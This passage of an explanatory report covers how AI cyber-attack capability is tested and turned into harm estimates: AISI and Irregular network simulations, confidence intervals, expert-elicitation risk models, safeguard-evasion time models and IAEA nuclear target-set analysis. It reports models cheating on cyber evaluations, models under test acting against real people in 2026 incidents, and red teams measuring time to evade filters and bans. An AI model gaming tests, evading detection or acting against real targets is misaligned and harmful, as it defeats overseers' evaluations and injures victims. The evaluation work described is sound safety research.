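The real range does not meet these assumptions. Its steps vary in difficulty, and what a model learns at one step can help it at the next. A model can also retry a failed step until its tokens run out, so a run usually ends when the budget is used up. The calculation predicts an average of about 18 steps for a model with Mythos Preview's 30% completion rate, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. It also predicts that a model averaging 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none. With only ten runs, both differences could be due to chance. They could also arise if some later steps were much harder than the early ones. In that case, improving at those steps would matter far more than improving equally at every step.

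Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares component and outcome scores. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 22 single challenges and ten long scenarios.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: attacking a small network | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
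| Single challenges: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The scenario score more than doubled, while the largest gain on single challenges was 15 points. This is expected from the calculation, though the newer model may also have become better at planning and recovering from mistakes, which the single challenges hardly test. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher on whole scenarios (59%) than on avoiding detection (52%). A model can't complete a scenario more often than it passes the hardest step, so avoiding detection must be easier in some scenarios than in the single challenges.

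### A harder network

AISI's newest published range has no planted attack route, so the models had to find their own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces the range, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that AISI designed to be secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as having three separate areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection software on its machines. The models' goal was to gain administrator control of the research area.

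Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours, and the five hours in the title of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to its fastest run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

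A mistake in setting up the network gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login details. The researchers also had to switch off one of Windows' main security features because it worked badly in a simulation. Both problems made the range easier, but neither had an obvious effect on how the models solved the rest of it. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. AISI plans a new version with two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

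### How much ten runs can establish

Ten runs leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is 7% to 65% with three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% with six. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a difference of three or more successes in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower for the first time, but its results on The Last Ones alone are not enough to establish this.

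The Zero Energy results are much clearer because the contrast is so large. After 12 successes in 12 runs, an evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the true success rate is at least 74%. But this applies only to repeated attacks on the same network. An evaluator would need more ranges to learn how the model would do on a different network, since more runs on the same one would reveal little about that. AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its single tasks because it has 70 tasks in that comparison and only a few ranges.

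Another difficulty is checking that a success is genuine. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An outcome score counts only the end result, so an evaluator has to read the record of a run to tell whether the model broke into the network or exploited a fault in the test.

### The cost of running a simulation

A single run costs little compared with a laboratory trial. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another model with published weights. At $85 each, the 40 runs in the calculation above would cost $3,400. On Zero Energy, the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

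Building the range takes much more time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The range was already saturated for the two strongest models, which both had completion rates of 100%, so only time and cost could distinguish them.

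A model may also fail a simulation only because it runs out of tokens. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget. An attacker with more money could therefore get further than the model did in the test. Results understate ability even more on AISI's single tasks, which AISI caps at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models could manage.

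### Defenders and choice of target

The Last Ones has no defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm might lead someone to disconnect the attacker. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered attacks by the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of publicly available ranges, found that models left warning signs when the network had defences. It also found that their results varied widely between runs.

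Newer models are much better at attacking, but there is less evidence that they are better at hiding. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on avoiding detection. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results therefore provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. Without them, a completed run is weak evidence about well-defended companies, but it is still good evidence about the many companies whose networks nobody monitors closely.

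The choice of network matters as much. The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and it has a guaranteed route through it. Zero Energy has no such guarantee, but it lacks the cloud services, real users and forgotten old machines that most real networks have. Old machines usually make an attack easier. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, so a simulation can underestimate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

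Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by testing models on real products. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of its 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and a mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. But the difficulty labels may not be very reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled easy and 17% of those labelled hard.

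Some successes in these simulations covered only part of an attack. In one case, the model ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally separates web content from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that barrier.

### Containment

A realistic outcome test gives a capable model attack tools, a goal and many hours to work without supervision. Several incidents in 2026, in which models under test acted against real people or organisations, are evidence that such a test needs strong containment, far more than a quiz does. In October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and said that more work remained.

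Containment also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access and AISI ran Zero Energy without it. This is one reason to treat the Zero Energy results as a minimum, as AISI does.

### From a completed run to real damage

Even a completed simulation covers only the middle of a threat pathway. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has got into the network, and Zero Energy turned out to begin further inside than AISI had planned. A real attacker would first have to gain that access and, if using a public version of the model, get past the safeguards that AISI had disabled for the tests.

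Both ranges also stop when the model gains control, before anyone has lost data, money or electricity. The size of the loss depends on the victim and on what the attacker does next. For example, an attacker who wants a ransom still has to stop the company from restoring its files and persuade it to pay.

The simulations do not measure uplift either. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not test how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. A skilled team might have succeeded without AI, in which case the model would mainly save it time and money. A novice almost certainly could not have, but the model needed no human help after receiving its goal. Testing the model alone therefore provides most of the relevant evidence about novices, who would need to contribute little once the model has access.

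## How do risk models turn test results into estimates of harm?

A completed attack simulation shows that a model can take over a network, but not how many criminals would use it or how much money their victims would lose. A risk model is meant to estimate such harms by explicitly calculating their probability and size from the actors involved and the steps they take. Evaluators can use each of their existing component tests to estimate one factor, then multiply the factors together. The main attempts so far concern cybercrime, and many of the numbers come from expert judgement.

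### A cyberattack in six factors

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a criminal group that sends carefully targeted phishing emails to a large American company. The group gets in, installs malware, gains administrator privileges, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario has six factors:

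1. the number of groups that carry out this kind of attack
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the probability that the phishing succeeds
4. the probability that the group then develops and deploys working malware
5. the probability that it then achieves its objectives
6. the economic damage from each successful attack

The first two factors give the number of attempts. The next three are conditional probabilities, which combine by the product rule, and the last converts the number of successful attacks into an estimate of harm in money.

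As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups make 20 attempts each a year, that the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, and that a successful attack costs the victim $5 million. Of the 2,000 attempts, 1% succeed, so the expected damage is 20 × $5 million, or $100 million a year. If AI raises the malware probability from 0.25 to 0.35, the damage rises to $140 million. If it also lets each group double its attempts, the damage rises to $280 million, but a test of malware writing would not measure the increase in attempts.

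### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study on the fourth factor only, because several benchmarks already test the coding skills that malware requires. They used Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Each challenge has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which is a rough measure of difficulty.

The researchers chose five challenges, with first solve times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest challenge a model could solve, and to estimate the probability that the criminal group would succeed in creating malware with that model's help. They told the experts to assume that the group had full access to the model's capabilities, and gave them a starting point of 25% for a group without AI, which professional forecasters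 had estimated in another study.

This kind of structured questioning is called expert elicitation. The experts worked in two separate groups. For each challenge, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it. The table gives the averages of their revised estimates, calculated from the individual answers in the paper.

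| First solve time of the hardest challenge solved | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The paper summarises these answers as 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest challenges. The models that took over AISI's simulated networks in 2026 have probably passed the top of this scale.

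The higher numbers come from very few people. Nine experts took part, but two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misinterpreted the question. That left five for the last three challenges, three in Group A and two in Group B.

The groups disagreed about what the challenges measure. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a set of isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively. With the other five factors held constant, Group A's final estimate multiplies the expected damage by 2.9 and Group B's by 1.5.

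Agreement within a group is weak evidence here because the members had talked to each other. One expert in Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest challenge from 75% to 30%. Another wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about how realistic a challenge was than how hard it was. The order of the questions may also have affected the estimates, since some participants felt pushed to raise theirs each time the challenge got harder. The experts were also sometimes answering different questions. Some asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the challenge every time or only once.

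### Nine attacks and simulated experts

In December 2025, a larger team extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack method, and ranked attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states). The last column shows whether expected harm in their models was higher or lower with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI.

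| Attacker level | Attack | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Up (the largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft with bought login details | Up |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Up |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Down |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Up |
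| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Up |
| 5 | Espionage | Down |

The researchers estimated the harm in each scenario by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into "tactics" from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its 14 tactics include gaining initial access and moving from one machine to another. The researchers kept the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and treated each as either succeeding or failing.

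In some scenarios, reconnaissance and tool preparation have an assumed success rate of 100%, since the attack cannot start without them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that roughly the same two stages account for more than half the cost of an average attack. The experts therefore have to remember to include any savings in these stages elsewhere in the calculation, as more attempts or a higher chance of success at later steps.

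The researchers based their estimates for a world without AI on past cases and published threat reports, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, they linked each factor to Cybench or to BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Nine human experts worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

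That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and some of the human experts' estimates of the rise in total harm were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts alone, with one human specialist checking for implausible values.

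### From guesses to a range of harm

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They first turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution for each factor. The computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Drawing every value from the same expert matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them. After many repetitions, the products formed a distribution of possible annual harm.

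For quantities, they used a distribution with the mean

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest possible ransom is $10,000, the most likely is $20,000 and the highest is $90,000, the mean is $30,000. The mean is higher than the most likely value because a few ransoms are large, so multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong answer.

The same formula helps explain the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce harm. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference to the ransom and again answers $20,000, but gives a narrower range of $10,000 to $30,000. The mean falls to $20,000, so the expected harm drops by a third even though the expert expected no change. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often narrowed their ranges in this way. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them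 down, so the reductions are not entirely an artefact, but they are poor evidence that AI makes espionage less harmful.

The models' estimates of harm were generally higher still if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor accounted for the increases. Because the factors multiply, the researchers used logarithms to calculate each one's share of the increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their success rate by half, harm would triple, and the number of attackers would be assigned log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase. Attempts per attacker were not the largest contributor in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attempts would attract more police attention.

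### Arguments without a number

A developer can also link test results to harm without calculating the harm. Goemans and colleagues took this approach in the cyber safety case template described earlier, which they published in November 2024, before either of the quantitative studies. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one directly.

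The template relies on two kinds of inference. "Decomposition" replaces a claim with claims about its parts, for example that the model adds no unacceptable risk through any of the listed attack scenarios. "Substitution" replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, the claim that the model cannot raise an untrained attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" becomes the claim that an untrained person using the model scores below the apprentice's level on a set of challenges. To set that level, evaluators need to know how untrained people and apprentices score with only internet search.

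The template treats every claim, including the assumptions behind each inference, as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could give each claim a probability, which would show how quickly doubts about individual claims add up. If an argument needs ten claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not.

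### Combining separate tests of safeguards

The quantitative studies assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, but in practice attackers may first have to get past its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to account for those safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, which collaborated on the work with Redwood Research and others, summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

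The method measures safeguards by how much time they add to an attacker's work. A red team tries to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the evaluators record how many useful answers each member gets and how long it takes. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, so the evaluators test bans separately. In the main test, they tell a red-team member when a ban would have happened and add time to that person's total. To find out how much time to add, a second team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. If someone spends 40 hours evading filters, would have been banned five times, and needs six hours to replace an account, the total is 70 hours. This total could be too high if people get quicker at replacing accounts with practice.

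The developer then puts the result into an "uplift model". For a given version of the AI system, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, so the integral is the average chance of success. Uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model.

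Safeguards delay attackers without changing their eventual chance of success. Suppose that a novice using an unprotected model would reach a 10% chance of success after 30 days and 90 requests. If getting those 90 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 10% only after 90 days. Now suppose that 20 people try each year, and that half would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90. Assume for simplicity that nobody can succeed earlier or improve their chances later. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 1 a year to 0.2. If 0.1 successes a year would be expected without AI, the uplift falls from 0.9 successes a year to 0.1.

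Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its six assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them cautious. Two of the assumptions are that attempts are independent and that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. The approach also works badly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because the developer would have no time to respond. In one simulated example, the risk crossed the threshold three months after someone found a way past all the safeguards, so a developer who could fix the problem within a month would have been in time. The three-month figure depends on the example's invented settings.

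### Criticism from safety engineers

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and some specialists from that tradition think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly begin once a model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that getting through testing without a crash is only part of the case. They want AI safety cases to also cover choices made before and during training, such as whether to remove hazardous material from the training data.

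They also criticize the cyber template for basing its claim about new kinds of attack directly on evidence that the developer will monitor for them and has an emergency plan, without arguing why that evidence is enough. The criticism is fair because monitoring may detect an attack only after the damage has started. Goemans and colleagues themselves list this problem and the developer's commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, but resolve neither.

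The complaint about timing applies less to Clymer and colleagues, because the developer in their paper keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the model is available. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a proof of concept for release decisions, but acknowledge that earlier decisions matter too. Neither paper says much about how to build a model that needs fewer safeguards, which is most of what the engineers are asking for.

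### Checking the estimates

Researchers cannot compare most of the quantitative studies' estimates with observed harm. Ransomware is common enough for them to check some of the figures for a world without AI, although victims often keep attacks secret and criminals rarely report failures. The effect of AI is harder to check because nobody can observe the same year with and without it. Estimates for a biological catastrophe would have no comparable events to check against.

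Murray and colleagues tested whether their human experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, which would be reasonable. Across experts, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This measures how the experts responded to disagreement, not how accurate they were, since the whole group could be wrong.

The modellers reply that trials comparing attackers with and without AI have limits too. Such trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, since no evaluator can recruit a state's best hackers to attack real espionage targets. They also cover only existing models, while experts can be asked about future ones. Nuclear regulators use expert elicitation for similar reasons. These are good reasons to ask experts, but they don't make the experts' answers accurate. Researchers could replace some of the guesses with measurements, for example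 by testing the malware step on a simulated network. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task and say that more capture-the-flag challenges won't help.

### Dependence and missing attacks

Dependence between steps can still make the result inaccurate, even though the calculation uses conditional probabilities. In the nine scenarios, the experts estimated each tactic's chance of success given only that the previous tactic had succeeded. This is exact if nobody can reach a tactic without completing all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues note that attackers may use tactics in a different order or repeat them, and they asked for a single probability to cover every use of a tactic in an attack. They accept this simplification to keep the model small enough for experts to fill in. Linking every factor to benchmark scores does capture one shared cause of success, a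 capable AI system.

The other factors can depend on each other too. If 100 groups each make one attempt with a 10% chance of success, 10 succeed on average. If AI attracts another 100 groups with a 2% chance, the average rises to 12, but a model that doubled the number of attackers without lowering their average skill would predict 20. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests handling such cases with copulas, which are functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. Copulas are flexible, but modelers still have to estimate how strong the relationship is.

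The choice of scenarios also affects the results. The researchers favoured attacks that were common in the past and included only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. So the finding that harm rose in seven of nine scenarios is not evidence that AI makes most kinds of attack worse. The models also leave out defenders' responses, because the researchers assumed that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do.

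The list of scenarios leaves out entirely new attacks, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example of what such a list can overlook, because every scenario begins with a number of human attackers and that intrusion had none. Murray and colleagues say that unforeseen attacks need a different method, and that covering more of the known ones would take many more models. They do not claim to have estimated the total risk from AI in cybersecurity.

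### How much precision the inputs justify

Multiplying uncertain numbers gives a result that is more uncertain than any of them. If each of the six factors in the first scenario is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 64. Rare but enormous losses increase the uncertainty further, because experts find it hard to judge how much these losses add to an average.

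For this reason, Goemans and colleagues prefer a threshold stated in words. Murray and colleagues agree that nobody should yet base decisions on their exact figures, but argue that the figures are useful for comparing risks and deciding which to reduce first. This overstates the figures' usefulness for now. A comparison needs less precision than a forecast, but it must still get the direction of a change right, and the simulated experts' narrow ranges can make an unchanged risk appear to have fallen.

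Their better reply is that publishing a number lets people see exactly where they disagree. The pilot study, for example, traced most of the gap between 72% and 38% to the question of whether a model that solves isolated challenges can also manage a real operation. Later attack simulations have partly answered that question. A verbal judgement that the risk was "moderate" could have hidden the disagreement. Clymer and colleagues similarly think that an uncertain model is usually better than none, provided developers treat its results cautiously when they depend heavily on the details.

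*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which some of the modellers helped to write, lists what remains unsolved. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on good practice. The lack of consensus already matters for companies, because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues note that the established methods come from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, and that nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI model.

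## How does nuclear security combine target sets and consequences?

Nuclear security analysts start with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards to the equipment an attacker would have to damage. They can do this because a nuclear site holds a known amount of radioactive material, and its engineers have usually already studied how its equipment could fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the procedure in *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), which covers sabotage, meaning deliberate acts that could expose people to radiation. Other guidance covers theft of nuclear material. IAEA guidance does not bind states, but many use it in their own regulations.

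### Screening sites by their possible harm

Each state first sets two thresholds. "Unacceptable radiological consequences" is the level of harm above which a site needs physical protection. "High radiological consequences" is a higher level, at which the most important equipment needs extra protection. States usually define the thresholds by radiation dose and by the amount and type of material released. The IAEA gives an example with three tiers, and a state with many sites can add more.

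| Worst possible consequence of sabotage | Protection |
|---|---|
| Below the "unacceptable" threshold | Prudent management |
| Between the two thresholds | The operator identifies and protects equipment and material whose sabotage could cause this level of harm |
| Above the "high" threshold | The operator also places a minimum set of essential equipment inside specially protected "vital areas" |

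The analysts then do a first screen based only on the site's inventory, the radioactive material it holds. They assume that sabotage succeeds and ignore guards, fences and anything that might limit a release. If the harm still could not exceed the thresholds, the site needs no further analysis.

Suppose the lower threshold is 100 units of harm. A small research site could cause at most 40 units if all its material escaped, so nobody needs to work out who might attack it or how. A large site that could cause 5,000 units stays in the analysis even if its guards are excellent and an attack is very unlikely.

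This kind of consequence screening relies on a physical limit to the harm, so it does not depend on an estimate of the attacker's skill. Ruling out a danger because an actor failed a component test does depend on such an estimate, since the conclusion holds only as long as the actor keeps failing at that step. An AI model may not have a comparable physical limit on the harm it could cause.

The screen can still go wrong if the inventory changes, so an operator who brings in more material would need to repeat it. The IAEA intends the procedure for use throughout a site's life, from design to decommissioning. The screen can also go wrong if it treats neighbouring facilities separately. For attacks launched from outside a site, the IAEA wants analysts to add up the possible releases from every facility there, because one attack could affect several. For example, two buildings that could each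 cause 60 units of harm would together exceed a threshold of 100, although each is below it alone.

### Working backwards from the harm

Sites that could exceed the "high" threshold go through a longer analysis:

1. The analysts gather information about the site, including its safety studies and the conditions it can be in, such as normal operation or shutdown.
2. They list the events that could lead to the harm, without asking whether any particular attacker could cause them.
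3. They build a "sabotage logic model", which shows how those events combine to cause the harm.
4. They consider the attackers' capabilities and may remove events that the attackers could not cause.
5. They replace the remaining events with the areas where someone could cause them, and work out which sets of areas would block every route if protected.
6. They choose one of those sets and test whether its protection is good enough.

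The IAEA's overview puts the logic model before the attack scenarios, while its detailed chapters develop the scenarios first and use them to build the model. Either way, analysts list the possible events before they exclude any on the grounds that attackers are too weak.

Some events can cause the harm by themselves, either by releasing material directly or by overwhelming the site's safety systems. Others cause harm only if the attacker also disables the systems that would normally deal with them. The logic model starts with the harm and divides it into these possibilities, joined by "or" where any one is enough and by "and" where several must happen together. Analysts continue dividing until they reach individual components. They also include the actions of the site's staff, since an operator who starts a backup system can prevent a release.

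Existing safety studies provide much of this logic, but they usually deal with accidents, so they can leave out combinations of failures that are very unlikely to happen by chance. If two safety systems each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being out of action, the chance that both are out is one in a million. But an attacker may be able to disable both deliberately, so that figure does not measure the risk of sabotage. The IAEA therefore tells analysts to add events that the safety studies excluded as too improbable, and not to assume that failures are independent when one attack could cause them all.

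An incomplete list of events would undermine every later step of the analysis. To reduce this risk, the IAEA recommends that analysts combine four methods: reviewing the site's safety studies, consulting lists from similar sites, examining each system for further weaknesses, and breaking the harm down into its possible causes. This search is more systematic than is possible under the cyber and biological frameworks, because a nuclear site has drawings and a fixed set of equipment, but it cannot prove that the list is complete.

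### Considering the attacker later

A "design basis threat" is a state's description of the attackers that a site must be able to resist, including their numbers, equipment and skills. States keep the details confidential. Analysts do not use this description to shorten the first list of events, even if the state wrote it before the analysis began.

The order matters because the threat can change. Suppose analysts remove an event from the model because no attacker in the design basis threat has the tools to cause it. If the state later decides that attackers may have those tools, the analysts can put the event back and repeat the later steps without studying the whole site again. If they had left the event out from the beginning, they might never have recorded that it was dangerous.

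Some events are so easy to cause that analysts assume they have already happened. The IAEA's example is the loss of electricity from outside the site, which the site's own guards cannot prevent. The analysts then have to show that the site would remain safe without outside electricity.

### Target sets and protection sets

Suppose that the analysts have reduced a site's logic model to four abstract elements:

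harm = A or (B and C) or (B and D)

The elements could be pieces of equipment, operator actions or areas. A target set is a minimal combination of elements whose loss is enough to cause the harm, which means that every element in it is needed. This site has three target sets: A alone, B with C, and B with D. Losing A and B together would also cause the harm, but B is unnecessary because losing A is enough.

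To prevent the harm, the defender has to protect at least one element of every target set:

no harm = (protect A) and (protect B or C) and (protect B or D)

Protecting B satisfies the last two conditions. Without B, the defender must protect both C and D. So the two minimal protection sets are {A, B} and {A, C, D}. The table shows where each set blocks the three routes, and what happens if the defender protects only A and C.

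| Protected | Route through A | Route through B and C | Route through B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Blocked at A | Blocked at B | Blocked at B |
| A, C and D | Blocked at A | Blocked at C | Blocked at D |
| A and C | Blocked at A | Blocked at C | Open |

The larger set can be the better choice. If staff have to enter B many times a day, protecting C and D may be cheaper and less disruptive. The IAEA suggests scoring each set on cost, effectiveness, how hard it would be to protect, and its effect on safety and daily operations. Protecting everything might not be safer, because extra barriers can slow emergency response.

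The equipment the defender must protect also depends on the condition of the site. If C is out of service for repairs, the attacker needs only B to complete the route through B and C. The defender must then protect A and B, since guarding C does nothing while it is out of service. If C is working but nobody can protect B, for example because B is the outside electricity supply, the defender has to protect A, C and D. Analysts therefore either study each condition separately or choose one for which the required protection would also be enough in all the others.

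On a real site, the IAEA applies this logic to areas, because designing separate security for every component would be unreasonable. Its own worked example is a fictional plant with ten components and two events that could start an accident. By the plant's logic, 12 minimal combinations of events cause the harm. Several components share a room, however, so these reduce to three combinations of areas, which six different protection sets would block. (The printed solution lists one of the six twice and omits another.)

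Shared rooms can also defeat the purpose of a backup. In the fictional plant, one safety system has two sets of equipment and needs only one, but an attacker could disable both from the same room. A drawing of how the system works might not show this, so the IAEA recommends that a team of safety and security specialists walk through the site and check where everything is. It also recommends considering security during design, when engineers can still put backups in different areas.

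Analysts use software to find the combinations that matter, because there are too many to work through by hand. The IAEA says the list of equipment needed to shut down a nuclear power plant safely contains a few hundred items. A list of 300 items has 44,850 possible pairs and nearly 4.5 million possible groups of three.

### Single steps and series of steps

In the example, A appears in both protection sets because losing it is enough to cause the harm. The IAEA says operators may choose stricter protection for such equipment than for equipment whose loss is only one step in a series.

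For example, suppose the protection at each element stops 90% of attackers. An attack on A succeeds 10% of the time, while an attack on both B and C succeeds 1% of the time if the two barriers are independent. To make A equally safe, the operator would have to stop 99% of attackers there.

As with the steps of a threat pathway, the barriers may not be independent, because attackers can differ in skill. If the same attackers always defeat both barriers, 10% succeed, so an operator who relies on a series needs barriers that fail for different reasons. A series can also help because damage at B may alert the guards or give staff time to make the site safe before the attackers reach C.

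The IAEA bases the level of protection on the number of steps, the amount of radioactive material and the possible consequences. A single step that could cause a small release may therefore need less protection than two steps that could cause a large one.

### Testing the chosen set

After the operator chooses a set of areas, the analysts check that it blocks every route. They then assess whether the site could detect intruders in those areas and delay them long enough for guards to respond, and whether the attackers in the design basis threat could still succeed. If the attackers could succeed, the operator can strengthen the areas. If that is impossible, the alternatives include making the equipment more robust, preparing emergency measures or revising the choice of targets.

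The analysts may also have to consider insiders, since a locked door does not stop an employee with a key. The IAEA uses a separate analysis for attacks launched from outside the site, because controlling who enters an area helps little if the attacker doesn't need to enter it. For these attacks, engineers estimate how much stress the equipment could withstand beyond what it was designed for.

### Target sets in US regulation

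The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant operators to identify the target sets that their security must protect (10 CFR 73.55(f)). The current aim of this protection is to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel.

The NRC's detailed instructions are in Regulatory Guide 5.81, which is not public. According to the NRC's notice *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the guide explains how to analyse, document and re-evaluate target sets, and which operator actions a plant may count as preventing damage. The NRC consulted only people with an established need to know, and it withheld both the guide and their 20 comments. Its list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, marks the 2010 original, the 2019 revision and a July 2024 draft as security-related.

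The secrecy is justified because an attacker could use a list of target sets to choose what to damage. But it also means that outside researchers can compare only the general rule with the IAEA's procedure, and cannot check the details that determine whether a particular combination counts.

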